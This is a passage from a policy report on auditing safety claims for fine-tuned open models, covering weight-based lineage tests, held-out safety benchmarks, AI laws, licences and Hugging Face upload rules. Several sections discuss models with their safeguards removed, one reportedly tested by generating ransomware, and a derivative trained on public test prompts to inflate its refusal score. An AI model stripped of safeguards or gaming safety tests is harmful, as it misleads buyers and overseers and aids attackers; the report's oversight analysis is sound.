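A derivative's card can also omit or misstate its base model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin, often because the card was empty. When a card names a base model, an auditor can check the claim against the weights.

Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance. Horwitz and colleagues found that the distance between two models' weights correlated almost perfectly with the number of parent-child links between them in the family tree. LoRA can allow a more exact test. If someone merges a rank-8 adapter into its base model, subtracting the base weights from the merged weights leaves matrices of rank 8 at most. Subtracting an unrelated model's weights would leave matrices of much higher rank.

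Distance alone does not show which model came first. To determine the order, Horwitz and colleagues counted extreme weight values, which tend to become more common during general training and rarer during fine-tuning. Across four collections of 105 image models, they correctly identified 83% to 100% of parent–child links, including their direction.

The method did worse on language models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied its direction test to 176 models from 16 families and got the direction right in 74% of cases. The paper's own method, which uses another member of the family as a "witness", got 95% right.

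Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Base-7B-Support came from Base-7B or the other way round, and has a coding derivative of Base-7B for comparison. The weight changes from Base-7B to its two derivatives should point in nearly unrelated directions. The changes from Base-7B-Support to the other two models overlap, because both include undoing the customer-service training. For each candidate parent, the auditor measures the overlap as the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The candidate with the lower cosine is the parent.

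If the two sets of changes are unrelated, the overlap is 0 from the parent. From the derivative, it is:

overlap = λ / √(λ² + 1)

Here λ is the size of the derivative's changes divided by the size of the witness's. When the two sizes are equal (λ = 1), the overlap is 0.71. When the derivative's changes are a tenth as large (λ = 0.1), the overlap falls to 0.10, so the test is less reliable for a lightly trained model. Li and colleagues measured averages of 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the derivative. Using every available witness instead of one raised accuracy to 99%.

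The witness test works only if the models belong to the same family, so the auditor has to establish that first. Li and colleagues used an existing test that compares models' outputs. It missed 14 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. About one honest uploader in eleven would therefore fail this test, so a failure should prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that the uploader's claim is false. The rate of false matches is reassuringly low when an auditor checks one named parent, but an auditor who compared an undocumented model with 10,000 unrelated candidates would get about four.

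These error rates may also be optimistic. Li and colleagues took the true family relations from model cards, some of which could be wrong. They did not test models whose makers had tried to hide their origin. Their method can usually place a merge of two relatives below their shared base, but it can't identify the models that went into the merge. It also can't confirm the base of an adapter published on its own, because the file contains no base weights. The auditor would have to load the adapter with the named base and check whether the combination reproduces the reported results.

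In principle, an uploader could prove a model's lineage with a cryptographic proof of the training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such a proof would take for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. The estimates add up timings of individual operations on artificial data, so they do not show that anyone has proved a complete training run at that scale.

### A true score on a bad test

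Suppose the firm adds all 440 SORRY-Bench requests to its training data, each with a refusal, and the derivative then complies with only 5% of them but 22% of similar requests. The hash will match, the log will be genuine, and a rerun, an attestation and a zero-knowledge proof will all confirm the 5%.

The evaluator should write new requests in the same categories, ones the uploader has never seen, and run them alongside the public ones. The new set may happen to be harder, so the evaluator should also run both sets on the base model.

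| Model | Public requests | Held-out requests |
|---|---|---|
| Base-7B | 10% | 11% |
| Base-7B-Support | 5% | 22% |

Here the base model does about equally well on both sets, so difficulty can't explain the derivative's jump from 5% to 22%. The derivative was probably trained on the test prompts, perhaps by accident, since public test prompts often end up in training data. Training on harmful requests paired with refusals is also a normal way to make a model safer, so the evidence against the firm is the gap between the two columns, not the presence of such data.

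Held-out requests lose their value once people can train on them, so the evaluator should run the model privately and replace the requests regularly. A limit on submissions keeps uploaders from testing many versions and choosing one that scored well by chance.

Keeping the test requests secret makes the evaluator's result harder to check. The evaluator can publish a hash of the requests before testing and release the requests once they are retired, so readers can check that they match the hash. The evaluator can also run the test in an enclave, which can keep the requests secret while proving which weights they ran on. This may be the best use of enclaves for open models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations hold private tests and run them on many companies' models. These organisations would not depend on any one funder, and AI companies would have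 no seats on their boards.

Held-out requests do not help if the test measures the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers define what they want to measure, use a representative set of tasks, analyse the errors and justify how the score supports the claim. For Base-7B-Support, a buyer would learn little about long conversations in Spanish from a verified score on single English requests. An attestation proves only that the firm ran the judge correctly, so it would not detect that the judge misses half of the harmful answers.

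## Whom the law can oblige to disclose, and how such duties are enforced

An uploader can ignore every step described so far, from registering a plan to publishing a log, unless someone can require them to comply. As of December 2026, the main AI laws of the European Union, California, New York, South Korea and China do not require the maker of an ordinary derivative to publish safety results. Their safety duties mostly apply to models trained with very large amounts of computing power, and fine-tuning uses very little. Some other duties apply to small derivatives, but they concern training data, labelling or reports to a regulator.

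### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its documentation duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission interprets "general-purpose" as normally covering any model that can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and 10²³ is roughly the number needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset.

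Uploading a model to a hub counts as putting it on the market under the EU AI Act, and the European Commission treats the uploader, not the hub, as the provider. The Act covers only models supplied as part of a commercial activity, though they can be free. A hobbyist with nothing to sell may therefore fall outside it, depending on how broadly the courts interpret "commercial".

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

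Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. Even the lower figure is far more compute than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Someone training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 790 billion tokens to reach it.

The Commission chose a relative test because the same fine-tuning data require more computing power on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. When someone fine-tunes all of a model's weights, the number of parameters is the same as in the original training and cancels out. The test is then, in effect, whether the fine-tuning data, counting repeated passes, exceed a third of the original training data. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently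 reach this level and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much safety a derivative has lost, since a small amount of harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Under the Commission's wording, a low-compute fine-tune that removed the safeguards from a very capable model could in principle count as a significant change in its systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the degree of change is assessed case by case. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.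 The Commission will base its enforcement on them, however, so an uploader with a small derivative faces little risk of enforcement for now.

### What an open-source modifier still owes

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including the new training data. The documentation includes the results of the model's evaluation, but the provider gives it to the regulator on request and does not have to publish it. The provider gives a second set of documents to firms that build the model into their products.

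Providers are exempt from both sets if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. An openly released derivative could therefore take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original and still come with no safety results.

The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the base model has systemic risk and the modifier crosses the threshold, the derivative has systemic risk too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Few people who fine-tune open models could afford enough computing power to incur these duties.

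### The 2026 amendment and the first enforcement

An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 neither suspended nor deferred these duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. It did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 for most uses, according to the reference page *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Those rules have no compute threshold, so once they apply, a firm that builds a small derivative into a recruitment tool will have to document how it tested the whole system, though mainly for regulators.

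The amendment also added two bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider can break the law without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk, which would be hard to show without test results. Someone who publishes a derivative of an image model therefore has a good reason to test it and keep the records, but no duty to publish them. Because the bans apply to AI systems, it is less clear how they apply to weights without the software to run them.

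Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates the office's first formal requests to model providers to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30.

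These letters went to companies, and the office seems likely to stay focused on companies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with them and expects to continue these. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If those 160 people reviewed every model uploaded to Hugging Face, each would have to review more than 600 a month.

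The office will therefore depend on tips. It has opened a confidential channel through which firms that build on general-purpose models can report a model's provider, along with a tool for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A firm that buys a derivative model and finds it much less safe than described in its model card could use the channel for firms only if the seller counts as a provider.

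### California, New York, South Korea and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a transparency report when they release such a model or a substantially modified version of it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their procedures for assessing catastrophic risks and summaries of the assessments. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Chae and colleagues point out that the law does not cover most open-weight models, because only a few models, all closed, are known or projected to exceed the threshold.

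New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar design, with the same compute threshold and revenue limit. It takes effect in January 2027 and adds no duties for small derivatives.

California's AB 2013 has no compute threshold, and it expressly counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if the result materially changes how the system performs. Anyone who makes such a system available to Californians, even free of charge, has to post a summary of its training data on their website. The summary covers twelve items, including the sources of the data, whether they contain personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data, but none of the items is a safety result. The law refers to AI systems and services, so an uploader could argue that it doesn't cover bare weights.

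AB 2013 is still useful to an auditor. If the summary for a customer-service derivative lists a dataset of unfiltered forum posts, the auditor knows to test for abusive language. AB 2013 also shows that a legislature can include fine-tuning in a disclosure law with a few words in a definition.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, while businesses of any size that offer generative AI products must tell users they are dealing with AI. The EU has had a similar rule for chatbots since August.

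China comes closest to requiring the test that this report uses as its main example. Since 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file it with the regulator. Technical guidance issued in 2024 for these assessments specifies a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and another of at least 500 that it should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. Many of the forbidden topics are political, so a pass is not evidence of safety in the sense used here. Someone who only uploads weights, without running a service, probably has no duty to file.

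### A worked example

Suppose a firm fine-tunes Base-400B, an imaginary open model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. A common estimate of training compute is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the base model. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the American threshold.

The firm trains on 20,000 customer conversations of 1,000 tokens each, three times, for a total of 60 million tokens. This takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.0004% of the compute used in the original training. Training an adapter instead would take somewhat less.

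| Law | What would trigger the duty | Position of the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, original compute known | More than 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of fine-tuning | Too small by a factor of 83,000; no provider duties |
| EU AI Act, original compute unknown | More than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of fine-tuning | Too small by a factor of 23,000; no provider duties |
| California SB 53 | Developer's own training above 10²⁶ operations | Not covered |
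| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As SB 53, with revenue above $500 million | Not covered |
| California AB 2013 | Fine-tuned system or service available to Californians | Probably covered; summary of training data |
| South Korea | Safety duties from 10²⁶ operations; user notice at any size | Notice to users if the firm offers a product there |
| China | Public service that could influence opinion | Assessment filed with the regulator if the firm offers such a service |

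Even if the firm used this amount of training to remove every safeguard from Base-400B, the first four rows would stay the same unless the Commission departed from its own one-third test. To meet that test, the firm would need to train on 5 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 billion conversations of the same length, each repeated three times.

A legislature that wanted safety results for derivatives would therefore need a trigger other than compute, such as commercial supply, the number of users, or a claim on the model card that the model is safe. Lowering the compute threshold would work badly because any threshold low enough to cover this fine-tune would also cover nearly every hobbyist who fine-tunes a large base model.

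### What happened when the law required trial results

The medical editors' 2005 rule made investigators register their trials. A 2007 US law also requires sponsors of certain trials to post their results on the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The detailed regulation defining which trials the law covered, the Final Rule, did not take effect until 2017. The first results under that rule were due in January 2018.

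DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and checked every trial whose results were due by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9%) on time, 964 late, and 1,523 not at all. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018, six months after the first deadline.

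The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the most experienced sponsors, measured by number of registered trials, as for the least experienced. They were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-industry sponsors outside the US government. Trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, with 31.4% reported on time. Large companies have staff who track such deadlines, while a university researcher may run one trial and move on. People who upload derivative models are probably far more often in the researcher's position than in a large company's.

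The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day a trial's results were late. DeVito and colleagues estimate that strict enforcement would have produced over $4 billion in fines by September 2019, or about $1.6 million for each late trial. They found no fines, and no public record of any other enforcement under the Final Rule. An FDA analyst told them that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance and concentrated on the highest-risk trials. The agency sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, to the drug company Acceleron, and threatened a fine if the company did not submit the results within 30 days.

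Europe had a similar experience. The European Commission required sponsors to post results on the EU register within 12 months of a trial's completion, with a final compliance date of 21 December 2016. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors had posted results for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials for which they were due (*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, 2018). The share was 68% for commercial sponsors and 11% for the rest.

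DeVito and colleagues conclude that compliance will improve only when regulators fine sponsors routinely. That is plausible, but they could not test it because no sponsor had paid a fine. Compliance varied widely among sponsors who faced the same unused penalty, which suggests that how well a sponsor is organised matters as well as its fear of being fined. A regulator might improve compliance considerably with reminders and simpler software before it fined anyone.

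### Public trackers and parliamentary pressure

Both research teams also built websites that name each sponsor and list its overdue trials. DeVito and colleagues update the American site daily. Unlike a fine, such a site requires no legal power, only a registry that outsiders can download and a rule clear enough for software to apply.

The American law is unusual in that outsiders can identify breaches from public data alone. Sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their own registry entries, so a sponsor whose entry shows an overdue trial is in breach even if the entry is out of date. A rule for derivatives could copy this by requiring a release date, a base model and a results field in the model card's metadata header. A program could then list every covered model with missing results, but checking whether reported results were true would still require rerunning the evaluations.

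There is little evidence that trackers work by themselves. The American tracker went online in 2018, and the share of trials reported on time was flat for most of the following year and a half. The tracker may have prompted some late reports or kept the on-time share from falling, but nobody can tell without a comparison group.

Trackers seem to have done more in Britain, where politicians used them. From 2018 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee pressed universities about their missing results, and the universities' reporting to the EU register then improved sharply. The committee could summon people to explain themselves. Universities also care about their reputation and public funding, so they have much more to lose from appearing on a list than an anonymous uploader does. The tracker's effect is hard to separate from the committee's, since the committee needed someone's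 figures to know whom to question.

Lawmakers have since strengthened the European rules. A newer EU regulation requires a summary of results within a year and leaves member states to set penalties. It has covered all ongoing drug trials since January 2025. In the UK, registering a trial and publishing its results within 12 months became legal duties in April 2026. We can't yet judge the effect of the UK change because results from the first trials to end under it are not yet due.

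Even at its lowest, the rate of reporting under these laws was far higher than the rate of safety disclosure by makers of derivative models. In the one model family where researchers have counted, only about 5% of these makers mention safety on their model cards. The comparison makes the laws look more effective than they are, because trial sponsors are professional organisations that already had to register. Still, it suggests that organisations that can be named and contacted can show a fair amount of compliance even when a duty is badly enforced.

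### Licences as a private mandate

A base model's developer can impose conditions through the licence, without legislation. Anyone who distributes a derivative has to accept those conditions to use the model. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 85% had an explicit licence, but 61.4% had a permissive one, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which requires little more than keeping the original notices.

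Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for models. It replaces the copyright notice with the model card, and anyone who distributes a derivative must state prominently in its card that they changed the model. It also incorporates a list of forbidden uses, and the developer can end the licence of anyone who seriously breaches that list.

The draft does not require anyone to test a derivative or publish results. Their separate safety card template does ask for new evaluations, but it describes itself as informational and leaves legal obligations to the licence. A developer who wanted to close this gap could add one condition:

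> If you distribute a Derivative Model, its Model Card must either give safety test results for those exact weights or state that you have run no safety tests on them.

A licence condition that asks for a sentence on the model card does not restrict how the model is used, so it avoids one common objection to responsible-AI licences. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not allow a licence to discriminate between fields of activity, as a ban on military use does.

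Enforcing the condition would be harder. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which lets an owner sue someone who copies a work without meeting the licence's conditions. Copyright generally requires a human author, and Chae and colleagues doubt that model weights qualify. If weights are not protected, the developer would have to rely on contract law and show that the uploader agreed to the terms. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, without clear notice. A developer can reduce this problem by making people click to accept the licence before downloading, though this is less convenient and will put off some users.

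Even with a valid contract, it is unclear who would sue. The base model's developer has the clearest right to, but would gain little from suing a hobbyist over a missing sentence and could lose goodwill among the people who make its model popular. It would also struggle to prove a financial loss. Users harmed by an unsafe derivative are usually not parties to the licence. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that most developers have no practical way of monitoring derivatives, and would rather rely on community reports, reputation and sanctions by the hub than on lawsuits.

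The condition would also disappear whenever a later uploader changed the licence, as often happens. It would probably be most useful as grounds for complaint. A developer who asks a hub to remove a derivative, or a firm that asks its supplier for test results, has a stronger case if the licence already requires those results.

### The case against a duty to disclose

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, is the best-known general attack on disclosure laws. They argue that such a law succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, disclosers present it well, and readers notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. They think readers nearly always fail to do this, because each new notice competes with hundreds of others. Lawmakers keep passing these laws because disclosure looks cheap and almost nobody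 objects to it.

Chae and colleagues add several drawbacks of disclosure from the same work. Compliance takes time, it burdens small competitors more, and well-educated readers gain more from the information than others do. One reply is that Ben-Shahar and Schneider had in mind a person facing pages of small print, whereas most readers of a structured record can be programs. A hub can filter on a field, a buyer's software can reject models without a result, and an auditor can find every card that claims a harmful-compliance rate below 5%. This reply is better than saying that model cards have expert readers, which is only partly convincing because many people who download a 4-bit model to run on a laptop are not experts.

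Their argument is much stronger against a requirement for long free-text safety sections. They would have predicted Hugging Face's experience with compulsory dataset headings, most of which stayed empty.

The burden on hobbyists is a more serious objection. A student who publishes an adapter for writing sonnets would have to choose a benchmark, check a judge and calculate an interval. Many would take the model down instead. The European Commission gave a similar reason for its high threshold, saying it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulatory burden.

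A law could avoid most of this burden by accepting "no safety tests run" as a complete answer. It would require tests only from firms that sell a derivative, run it as a service or claim that it is safe. Some firms would try to pass as hobbyists, for instance by publishing a model through an employee's personal account, but a firm that wants customers eventually has to put its name on the product.

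Disclosure duties are harder to enforce against anonymous and foreign uploaders. The AI Act applies to providers "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union", according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but a regulator can't fine someone it knows only by a username. The Act requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it whom the authorities can contact. Open-source providers are exempt unless their model has systemic risk, so the uploaders who are hardest to find don't have to name a contact.

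A disclosure mandate that applied only to uploaders would burden honest, identifiable people and leave the makers of deliberately unsafe models alone, as critics sometimes say of mandates in general. Someone who strips a model's refusals and publishes it under a pseudonym will not file a safety report, whatever the fine.

However, lawmakers can place the duty on someone they can reach. The Commission already does this when a developer clearly excludes the EU market but another firm builds the model into a product sold there anyway. It treats that firm as the model's provider. A similar rule for derivatives would make a firm that deploys an anonymously uploaded model responsible for having test results, whether it gets them from the uploader or runs the tests itself. This would not protect people who download the model for their own use, but they get it from a hub, which is identifiable and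 controls what appears on the model's page.

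## What a model hub can require at upload

A model hub can set conditions for uploads without new legislation. These conditions also bind anonymous and foreign uploaders, because everyone who publishes there needs the hub's servers. Medical journal editors had the same kind of power in 2005, when their refusal to publish unregistered trials caused a surge in registrations. Hugging Face already has nearly all the tools it would need to require safety results, though it built most of them for other purposes and enforces its existing rules unevenly.

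### The levers, from mildest to strongest

| Lever | Hugging Face today | Possible use for safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled fields | Some training software adds metadata at upload | Enter the base model, weights hash and test settings |
| Visible label | Notice on models tagged as unsuitable for all audiences | "No safety results for these weights" |
| Automatic tests | Malware scans | A short refusal test on chat derivatives |
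| Search ranking | "Unranking" is a sanction in the content policy | Lower placement for false records |
| Verified badge | Benchmark scores produced on the hub's own computing service | The same badge for safety tests |
| Gated download | Uploader's choice | Compulsory for some high-risk models |
| Refusal to list | Removal of content and suspension of accounts | Blank records, and false ones that the uploader won't correct |

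Training software loads the base model, so it can fill in the base model field with the name and hash automatically. An uploader who wanted to hide a model's origin would then have to delete a correct entry, whereas today they can leave the field blank.

The hub should automatically add a "no safety results" label whenever the results field is empty. Hugging Face makes visitors click through a notice to see some models, but it relies on uploaders to add the tag that triggers the notice. Probably at least 95% of derivatives would carry the new label, and people stop noticing a warning that is on almost every page. The label would be more useful as a search filter, so that a firm looking for a customer-service model could exclude models without reported results.

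Automatic testing is already routine for malware. Hugging Face began scanning files in November 2021, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands of Malicious Files to Hugging Face Repository*. It later added a scanner from the security firm Protect AI, after someone posing as the genetics company 23andMe published a model containing code that searched for passwords. People downloaded the model thousands of times before anyone noticed. Visitors can see the scan results before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A refusal test needs more computing than a malware scan because it has to run the model, which takes minutes on a GPU, instead of only reading the files.

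Hugging Face awards its "verified" badge when a benchmark is run on its own computing service with the Inspect framework. But the benchmark's owner must ask the company to add it to an approved list, and the four examples in Hugging Face's documentation all test knowledge, reasoning or maths. Hugging Face could easily start by approving one set of harmful requests and one of harmless ones. The badge also depends on the hub's security, which AI agents breached earlier in 2026, so the hub should sign its results as well as display them.

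Outsiders can submit scores for any model, but EvalEval notes that the model's author can close the submission or hide the result. If someone found that Base-7B-Support complied with 22% of harmful requests, the firm could take that figure off its page. The hub should let authors reply to safety results but not close or hide them.

Hugging Face's content policy provides a basis for the stronger measures. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes the sanction of "unranking" in *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026). Before uploading, users also "must take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could help generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Requiring a safety record would extend this approach and add evidence that the uploader had taken some steps.

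Gating is weaker than it sounds, because the uploader chooses whether to use it and what to ask of users. Hugging Face's *Models* lists gating among the hub's ordinary features. If users only have to accept conditions, gating will stop very few of those who intend to break them.

Other hubs use some of the same measures. GitHub, which hosts code and some models, prohibits projects that promote using AI tools to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It considers context, including how each project is configured and marketed. Google's Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score out of 10, based partly on its documentation. Civitai, a hub for image models, banned models of real people in May 2025. None of the three is known to require safety test results from people who upload chat derivatives.

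### How Hugging Face enforces its current rules

Hugging Face bans content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. On 11 November 2026 the news site Transformer published an investigation into how the company applies this rule. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July the hub held more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

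In early October Hugging Face removed one of these models, which had been named for offensive cyber operations. The same uploader still had several similar models on the hub, and other uploaders were openly marketing theirs for attacks. According to one model's page, its makers had tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

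The removed model differed from some of the models that stayed up mainly in how its uploader described it. If the company is judging models by their descriptions, an uploader can comply by changing a name. Even that rule would not fully explain the company's decisions, because models with equally explicit descriptions stayed up. A test of the weights would at least give the same result whatever the uploader called the model.

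The uploader of the removed model advertises that another of its derivatives refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Most derivatives come with no such figure. A disclosure rule would not discourage uploaders who advertise low refusal rates, and it could help people find the most compliant models if the hub let them sort by harmful-compliance rate. The hub should therefore let visitors filter for models that have results, but not sort them from most to least compliant.

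Other investigations found similar gaps. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models explicitly designed to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, all of which violate Hugging Face's content policy. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company had earlier taken down models that imitated Xi Jinping singing but left up equivalent ones of Joe Biden. Journalists went looking for these cases, so they don't show what share of violations the company misses.

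Two reviews give a rough measure of the safeguards on Spaces, the apps that people run on Hugging Face's own servers. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the image-editing models behind the most prominent Spaces by giving them a picture of a clothed woman and asking for a topless version. Seven of the top nine complied. According to a senator's letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces found that only 3% showed any sign of checking their output and none checked users' prompts or images.

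The letter cites press reports that Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards but considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the platform. A week after its report, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space will produce such images, and ran it on the hub. The two positions are compatible because filtering every prompt as users type it is much harder than testing each app once in advance, and a rule at upload needs only the advance test.

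### The defence for hosting models without safeguards

The developer of a tool for removing safeguards told Transformer that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He also says most demand comes from legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the investigation. Security staff plausibly need such models, since a model that refuses to discuss an exploit is little help to someone trying to block it. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that these models are useful for investigating vulnerabilities.

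Determined criminals could also remove the safeguards themselves. Woodward replies that this differs from handing the finished product to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks and points out that developers lose control of a model once they release it.

How much the gap matters depends on what the base model can do. In September 2026, Anthropic tested a leading open model and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed. A model that can't write working code is a much smaller problem without its restrictions, even if it complies with harmful requests at the same rate.

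Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Transformer that he felt torn. He would like a middle course between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost no restrictions. A hub could take a middle course on access by offering the nearly unrestricted models only to people who can show a reason for using them.

### What NVIDIA's purchase commits the hub to

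On 2 September 2026, NVIDIA signed an agreement to buy Hugging Face. The price is about $11.9 billion plus up to $1 billion to retain staff, and the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

NVIDIA has publicly promised that the hub will remain an open platform, continue to support models from every developer, and work with other companies' chips and clouds. It mentions safety and model evaluation only among the things its engineers and infrastructure "can help improve". It sets no date or standard for either, and does not say uploaders will have to publish safety results.

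These commitments do not rule out such a requirement if it applies to everyone. Refusing to list models would be harder to reconcile with a promise to support every developer, which is another reason to use milder measures where they work.

Ownership also creates a conflict of interest. NVIDIA has published more than 500 models on the hub, so it would be running the tests and awarding the badges for its own models as well as its competitors'. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises a similar concern about whether NVIDIA will steer developers towards its products. Nusca's *It's official* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's founders reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA a year earlier to keep their independence. The hub could reduce the problem by publishing its test code and logs, and by letting an outside body choose the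 tests.

### What happened when other platforms relied on self-declaration

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers of new and updated apps to fill in a privacy label stating which data the app collects. Apple publishes the label without checking most of it. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 apps from the British App Store. About 22% declared that they collected no data. Of those, 80% contained at least one software library used for tracking, and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as the researchers opened them. An app may contain a library without using it, so the 69% figure is stronger evidence that many labels were wrong.

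Google introduced a similar "data safety" section in 2022. In *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies. It rated 16 labels "poor" and 15 "needs improvement", and three apps had no label. Google objected that a company's privacy policy often covers many products, so it can legitimately differ from one app's label. That is a fair criticism of Mozilla's method, but it doesn't apply to Kollnig and colleagues, who observed what the apps did.

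Some of the errors were honest mistakes. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iOS developers fill in privacy labels for their own apps. The developers misread Apple's definitions and did not always know what data the third-party code in their apps collected. People who make derivative models are in a similar position, since few of them know how the original developer trained the base model to refuse.

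Software package registries provide evidence on a different requirement, a signature proving who published the package. PyPI, the main registry for Python, accepted signatures for years without requiring them. When its administrators withdrew the feature in 2023, they found that the previous three years' signatures came from 1,069 keys, and that outsiders could meaningfully verify only 36% of those keys. Even if the verifiable keys had made all the signatures, those signatures would have covered 0.3% of the files uploaded.

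In late 2024 PyPI introduced attestations, and roughly 17% of uploads carried one in 2025. That is a large improvement for a voluntary scheme, and it happened because a popular publishing tool creates the attestations automatically, which saves people work.

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) compared Hugging Face with three other registries in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*. Nearly all packages were signed on Maven Central, a Java registry that requires signatures, while signatures were rare on Hugging Face and the other two. The researchers concluded that requiring signatures increases their number, that good tools improve their quality, and that news of attacks has little effect on either.

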